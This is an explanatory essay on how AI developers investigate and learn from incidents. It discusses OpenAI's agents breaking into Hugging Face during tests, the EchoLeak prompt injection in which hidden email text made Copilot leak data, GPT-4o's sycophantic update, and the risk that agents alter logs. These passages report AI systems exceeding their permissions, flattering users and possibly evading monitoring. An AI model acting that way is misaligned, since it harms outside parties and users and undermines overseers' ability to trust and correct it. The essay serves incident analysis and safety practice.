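OpenAI says the system it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this assessment itself, and during the investigation it had improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. Like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the result is better evidence about a repeat of the same event than about a different one.

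An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. In June the monitoring tool worked and the responders found the right test, but they let it run. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Readers of the July post could not have drawn this lesson, because the post did not mention the June alert.

That post did, however, name a "primary lesson", which was that the security and safety of models must keep pace with their abilities. This lesson is so broad that almost nothing in the August reports could have contradicted it. The agents' discovery of previously unknown flaws supports it. But OpenAI already had monitors that could have caught the attack and was not running them on these tests, and its staff had already seen several signs of trouble. Those failures had less to do with the pace of progress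 than with who was watching the tests and who could stop them. By choosing a primary lesson before it had identified all the lessons, OpenAI directed attention to the power of its models and away from its own decisions.

### The critics and the outside inquiry

Critics of the July statements mostly wanted more detail. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but would not say when, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the company was still investigating. OpenAI's July post quoted Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. Four days later, he asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack so that others in the industry could study them, and to contribute $100 million worth of computing to cyber defence, according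 to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

Security expert Marcus Hutchins called the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. The July post partly supports his view, because it devotes a section to how useful such models could be to defenders and invites them to apply for access. The August report is harder to dismiss as publicity, because it describes the decision to let the June test continue.

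The outside inquiry answered a question quoted in Fortune's article about how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI and the researchers had agreed to limit the inquiry to seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they cooperated or hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. The agreement left out how much damage the agents did, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and remedies were adequate. Wijk and colleagues therefore can't confirm the claim about monitoring or say whether the planned changes to training will work.

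The three researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and the extra visits gave them much better evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search would tend to miss agents that used the message board but took no part in the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board. The researchers estimate that their final data covered slightly more than 90% of what agents did on the board during the main week.

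They could not question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. It made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they sometimes took a while to notice them. They did not see it lie, but they admit they might have missed it. This weakens their account of motives more than their count of messages, which they could check against the files.

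OpenAI could remove unpublished information from the researchers' report. It limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though the researchers' private report to the company had more than a hundred. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The researchers say that, apart from the cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

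Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent" and praise OpenAI for bringing in outsiders while its own investigation was still going on. They disclose in a footnote that they worried about discouraging other companies from doing the same, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting, editing and agreeing to cuts. They stand by their conclusions, but the report's counts and chronology are probably more reliable than its generally appreciative tone towards the company.

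The biggest gap concerns how OpenAI's staff handled the early signs, which the company said in August it was still reviewing. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to ask the on-call staff why they let the June test run, so the August reports give only the company's version of that decision.

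## How AI developers can learn from incidents still under investigation

OpenAI supplied the evidence for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and had a say in its questions and text. A developer in that position does much of the work that aviation divides among investigators, manufacturers and regulators. The steps described so far still apply to AI, but some are easier to carry out, while mistakes are more likely in others.

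### How AI incidents differ from air accidents

Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They want a US federal body that can compel documents and testimony. Until one exists, an AI developer usually has no final report to wait for, so it has less reason to delay design changes. The manufacturer of the invented jet put off replacing its sensors because a bench test was due in a month, but AI incidents rarely have a scheduled test to wait for. But if the developer's first explanation is wrong, it may never be corrected.

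The developer usually investigates its own incidents, as AECL did with the Therac-25. This makes false lessons more likely, because the developer has an interest in blaming a small fault that it has already fixed.

Reruns can help with both problems. Investigators can't repeat a crashed aircraft's last flight, but a developer that has kept the model and the environment it ran in can run the same task a thousand times, measure how often the behaviour occurs and test one change at a time. Reruns can also mislead, because a language model's output is partly random. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files in 3% of runs. An engineer rewrites its instructions, runs it 20 times and sees no deletions. Even if the rewrite did nothing, there was a 54% chance of 20 clean runs (0.97²⁰). The engineer needs about 100 clean runs before that chance falls below 5%.

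Developers can often undo a change to an AI product within days, whereas an airline may need months to modify a fleet. Quick, reversible changes need less evidence, so AI developers have more reason to act early. But a successful rollback can lead them to stop looking for the cause, as the switch repair did at AECL. If the behaviour stops, the developer knows that the update contributed to it but not which part of the update was responsible.

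Copies of a model share the same flaws. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a failure that seriously harmed one in a million of them would harm 500 people a week. Harm on that scale is a strong reason to act early. A thousand test runs would almost certainly miss a failure that rare. Copies also make weak evidence look strong. Hundreds of agents running the same model may give the same reason for an action, but their accounts are not independent, especially if they have read each other's messages.

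### What to preserve and report

An engineer can choose between explanations of an incident only if the evidence that would distinguish them still exists. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups and lists the evidence relevant to each.

*System factors* are part of the agent before anyone gives it a task. They include its training data, the feedback and methods used to train it, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding (the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools). *Contextual factors* come from the particular task or its surroundings, such as a vague request, a tool with too much access or a web page with malicious text. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. This term describes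 patterns in the agent's behavior and does not imply that it thinks like a person.

Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that could read its users' email. Researchers found that an attacker could use hidden instructions in an email to make Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. The system factor was scaffolding that failed to catch the malicious text or the leak. The contextual factor was that the agent read an inbox to which strangers could send text.

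It is less clear why Copilot followed the hidden text. It may have mistaken the text for a request from its user, or it may have identified the text as malicious and followed it anyway. Marking more clearly which text comes from the user might help in the first case, but probably not in the second. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the model's reasoning and the prompts it received.

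Some of this evidence is too private for a report that many people will read, so the framework separates what to report from what to keep for investigators:

| Evidence | Include in the incident report | Keep for investigators | Mainly helps to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version | All inputs and outputs of the model and the other components, with times and the model's reasoning | All three groups |
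| System | Exact model and version, public documentation, settings such as the random seed | Training methods and data, a log of changes, scaffolding code, secure access to the same model | System factors |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool lets the agent do and who can use it | Each action attempted, what came back, errors, and the tool's state before and after | Contextual factors |

Time limits on storage can make all this impossible. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a policy violation, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could have nothing stored. If a problem is discovered after six weeks, the ordinary logs may be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent can do more damage, for instance when it can spend a user's money. Someone also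 needs the authority to stop routine deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

Logs have two further weaknesses. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its action, so it can support a hypothesis about motive but not prove it. An agent with enough access can also change the logs. METR's *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (October 2026) argues that developers should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as carefully as other critical security systems. The simplest precaution is to send logs to a computer that the agents can't reach.

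### A quick inquiry, then a deep one

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, the investigations of the worst ones.

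METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a narrower one could first give the public basic facts, such as which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards. The full investigation would cover whether the agents deceived anyone or colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, which parts of their training encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

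To answer the deeper questions, investigators would need to interview staff and read complete transcripts. They would also run the models in situations like the original one, changing one detail at a time. To find where the behaviour came from, they could have an AI model search the training data for similar episodes and count them. The most demanding test is an *ablation*, in which the developer retrains the model without one part of the data and checks whether the behaviour disappears.

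Reruns matter because a harmful action can have an innocent explanation. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the follow-up work "model forensics" and notes that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign reasons. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database backup. It might have disregarded an instruction it understood, or mistaken the backup for a temporary file. An investigator can rerun the task with the file clearly labelled. If the deletions stop, confusion is the better explanation, and it would have been wrong to treat the incident as disobedience. Developers still can't assume that the next case will be benign because most past ones were.

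A quick inquiry can support interim measures such as tighter permissions. Changes to training usually depend on why the model acted, so they should wait for a deeper inquiry if the interim measures are holding. The August inquiry at OpenAI was a quick one and did not rerun the research model. In October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities. The test is a useful check on a safeguard, but it doesn't explain the attack. By early November METR had not listed a deeper inquiry among its publications.

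METR stands to benefit from its own proposal because it would be an obvious choice to run these inquiries. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. Its case also draws on evidence beyond Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that in May METR had used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

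### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o became much more flattering after an update in April 2025, and OpenAI explained the problem twice within a week. The case shows how a developer can act well on little evidence while its explanation of the cause is still changing.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model's responses were sycophantic. They flattered users, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

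The rollback was a robust change because it would remove everything the update had added, whichever part was responsible. OpenAI could also release the update again if it turned out to be harmless. Waiting for an explanation would have left hundreds of millions of people with the faulty version.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April (VentureBeat, 2025). The company attributed the model's flattery to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not allowing for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, steer the model away from sycophancy in training and let more users test future versions. The software developer Simon Willison found this account "relatively thin".

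Three days later, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison (2025) compared to a good engineering report on a service failure. It explained that OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers with several *reward signals*, which make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update had also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI thought these changes together had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

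| | 29 April | 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too much weight on short-term feedback | Several changes that looked good separately but may have done harm together |
| Certainty | Stated as fact | An "early assessment" |
| Why OpenAI missed it | Hardly discussed | No test for sycophancy before release. Good results with users outweighed testers' doubts |
| Main remedy | Better use of feedback, and more testing | Let problems of behaviour block a release, even if the measurements look good |

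OpenAI's second account still presented user feedback as part of the cause, but no longer as the whole cause. It was also less certain than the first, which is unusual and to OpenAI's credit. A developer that had read only the first post might have given user ratings less weight but kept combining changes without testing the combined result for flattery.

OpenAI could test its second explanation by ablation, which means comparing versions of the model with different changes left out. The three changes it named can be combined in eight ways, including none and all three. The company says it often tests small adjustments independently before combining them. If it did so here, it already had five of the eight versions: the old model, the released model and one with each change alone. Training the other three, each with a different pair of changes, would help show which combination produced the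 flattery. Ten changes would give 1,024 combinations, but leaving out one change at a time would take only ten versions. OpenAI had no sycophancy test before the release, so it would have to run a new test on the old versions, if it kept them. It reported no ablation on 2 May.

OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly" off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. The Decoder, summarising a later New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but that managers approved it anyway because users came back to it more often. In both accounts, people who had used the model had doubts, and managers gave more weight to favourable numbers. The accounts differ on whether the testers had named the problem, which outsiders can't settle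 without the testers' notes.

Neither post made clear that the rollback could remove only what had changed since the earlier version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) dates one of the first signs of trouble to March, before the April update, when OpenAI's leaders received a flood of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. The Decoder says the restored version had problems with sycophancy too. A developer should therefore run its new test on the restored version before telling users that the problem is over.

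People can raise questions about a model long after it has left the product. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*, reported that OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o by 13 February. A developer can retire a model from sale without deleting it, but while people are still asking how the model behaved, somebody should decide deliberately whether to keep it.

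### Learning from a competitor's incident

On 30 April 2025, an engineer at another AI company had only OpenAI's first post and what users had shared online. In the post, OpenAI reported that the update had made GPT-4o more flattering and drew an inference about short-term feedback. The observation alone was enough to justify a test. The engineer could write 100 questions in which a user proposes something unwise, and ask them of both the company's current model and its previous one. People who didn't know which model had written each answer could then count the answers that encouraged the user. If the count rose from 10 for the previous model to 25 for the current one, the increase would be hard to attribute to chance, and the company would have a problem to fix regardless of what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

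The inference was worth recording in the engineer's list of hypotheses, but it did not justify a change to training. OpenAI pointed out on 2 May that user ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

A developer can also search its own logs for the same kind of event. After the summer's incidents, METR (2026) did an initial scan of its past tests of AI agents and said it had no evidence that any agent had hacked outsiders. It promised more detail later, so this result is provisional. Such searches can turn up old events. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a 30 July disclosure about badly configured tests dating back to April.

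Several companies may disclose similar incidents within a few weeks even if AI systems have not suddenly become more dangerous. On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put three recent incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at level 2 on its own scale for loss of control. It raised the question of whether the leading companies had crossed a shared threshold of ability, and sensibly left it open. The models may well have crossed one, but one company's disclosure can also lead others to search their records or publish what they already knew. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst should compare the dates of the incidents rather than the dates of the announcements.

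Other developers had enough reason to check their own barriers before that question was settled, because the Institute reported that agents had broken out of their limits and acted against real systems without specific permission.

### What incident databases can support

Engineers who want to study more than one case can use public databases, which mostly collect news stories and voluntary reports. These databases differ in what they count as an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm. They also ask when one incident ends and another begins, and whether a recurring failure should count once or many times.

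OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), for example, is a single entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, but it covers break-ins by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which happened at different times and had different victims. Anyone counting entries would therefore count them as one incident. An AI system wrote the summary, and the monitor carries a warning that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views.

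Researchers can clean up such data, but they can't add facts that journalists never had. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,331 incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD monitor. They removed duplicates, and two people classified each incident independently. On a sample of 150, the two agreed only moderately about what had failed. They scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their results about failures as provisional and make no claims about causes.

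They found that harm to children appeared more often alongside misuse, weak governance or an unsuitable setting than alongside defects in the model. This may be true, but news reports would tend to produce that pattern anyway, because a reporter can see that pupils used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates but can't see a badly chosen reward signal. Until OpenAI's post of 2 May, someone classifying the GPT-4o update from press reports could have recorded the flattery but not the combination of training changes that OpenAI came to suspect of causing it.

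The counts also don't account for how much each system is used. If one company's chatbot has 30 entries and another's has 10, but the first has six times as many users, then the first has half as many entries per user. More entries this year than last may reflect more use, more press interest or more harm, and an absence of entries may only mean that incidents went unnoticed.

A database can still show that a kind of failure has happened at least once, which is enough to add a hypothesis to a list or a case to a test suite. Jiao and colleagues describe a case at a school near Baltimore in which a security system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun and armed police handcuffed a pupil. An engineer designing such a system might not have considered that error. The case is a good reason to have a person check an alert before anyone calls the police, even without an estimate of how often such systems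 fail.

### Duties to report before the inquiry is over

Some developers must tell a regulator about an incident before they understand it. Four sets of rules matter most in Europe and the United States:

| Rule | Who reports | First report due | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 days | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
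| EU general-purpose AI code, safety chapter | Companies that have signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

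Sidhu and colleagues set out the deadlines for Article 73 and SB 53. The later European dates come from amendments that took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those later dates. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives New York's starting date, and the governor's office announced the 72-hour deadline when the governor signed the act in December 2025.

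The European rules provide for reporting in stages. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Under the code, as Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, a company updates its first report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days. These updates are far more frequent than aviation's yearly interim statements. The reports must also include a root cause analysis, which could tempt a company to name a cause too soon. The first report can instead list the hypotheses and the evidence that would decide between them.

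Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that copies the faulty version before rolling it back can protect its users without destroying the evidence.

Many incidents worth learning from fall outside these rules. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. California's mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this clearly increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it. New York has adopted the same definition. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only if it fit that exception. The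 GPT-4o update probably would not have counted in the week it happened.

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI. A developer that investigates only the incidents it must report will therefore miss much of what it could learn without anyone being harmed.

### A one-page procedure

The deadlines below are suggestions. They run from when someone suspects an incident or, if the incident is a competitor's, from the first public account of it. If the law sets a shorter deadline, that deadline applies.

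| Step | Owner | Own incident | Competitor's incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the model version, logs, settings and tool state, and stop routine deletion | Infrastructure lead | 1 hour, in parallel with containment | Save a dated copy of each public account on day 1 |
| Restrict or roll back the system | On-call engineer, with authority to act alone | 1 hour | Only if own tests find the problem |
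| Check whether the law requires a report | Lawyer | 24 hours | Not needed unless own logs show a similar event |
| Separate observations from inferences | Incident lead | Day 2 | Day 2 |
| Write down the hypotheses, including "something else", and what would refute each | Engineer who did not build the failed part | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Search logs and rerun the task, with enough runs to detect the behaviour | Testing lead | Day 7 | Day 7, on own models |
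| Choose interim measures, each with an expiry date | Head of product | Day 7 | Day 10 |
| Publish what is known, assumed and changed | Incident lead | Day 10, or at once if users need to protect themselves | Only if own users need to act |
| Decide whether to invite outside investigators | Chief executive | Day 14 | Not needed |
| Mark each lesson as confirmed, narrowed, refuted or not addressed | Someone who did not propose it | Every 4 weeks | When a new account appears, or after 4 weeks |

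The first two steps can conflict. If copying the evidence would take hours and people are in danger, the on-call engineer should stop the system first. A complaint should trigger the procedure as readily as an automatic alert does. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Managers may object to the cost of all this, of which storage is a small part. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case had produced five million tokens, at about four bytes of text per token, their transcripts would fit on a 32-gigabyte memory stick. Logs from ordinary customers are much larger and contain private conversations, and privacy is a better reason than cost to limit how long a company keeps them.

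Staff time is the larger expense, but a small company can give one person several of the roles, and the written record of a minor fault might be three lines. METR reserves the deep inquiry it proposes for the most serious incidents, because such an inquiry takes outsiders weeks and may require the company to retrain models.

The objection about liability is harder to answer. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting and sharing incidents. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a man who attempted suicide in March 2025, shows that companies have reason to worry. The complaint, which contains allegations and not findings, says OpenAI "later admitted" that GPT-4o had skewed towards overly supportive but disingenuous answers. That description comes from OpenAI's post of 29 April, which was about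 an update released almost a month after the events in the lawsuit.

A more careful sentence would have been harder to use in this way. OpenAI might have written, "The version of GPT-4o that we released on 24 and 25 April flattered users more than the one before it, and we don't yet know which change was responsible." This identifies the version and the dates without asserting a cause, and it gives other developers more information than the original did.

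A company that stays silent also takes legal risks. Two of the claims in the same complaint are for failure to warn, and the complaint also quotes former employees, whom OpenAI could not have kept quiet by publishing less. In US federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent, but this rule doesn't protect what the company writes about the repair, so a jury might see an internal list of hypotheses. A company's lawyers can reasonably ask engineers to leave out speculation about colleagues' conduct, but they have a much weaker case for delaying a warning that users need or deleting logs that could show what happened.
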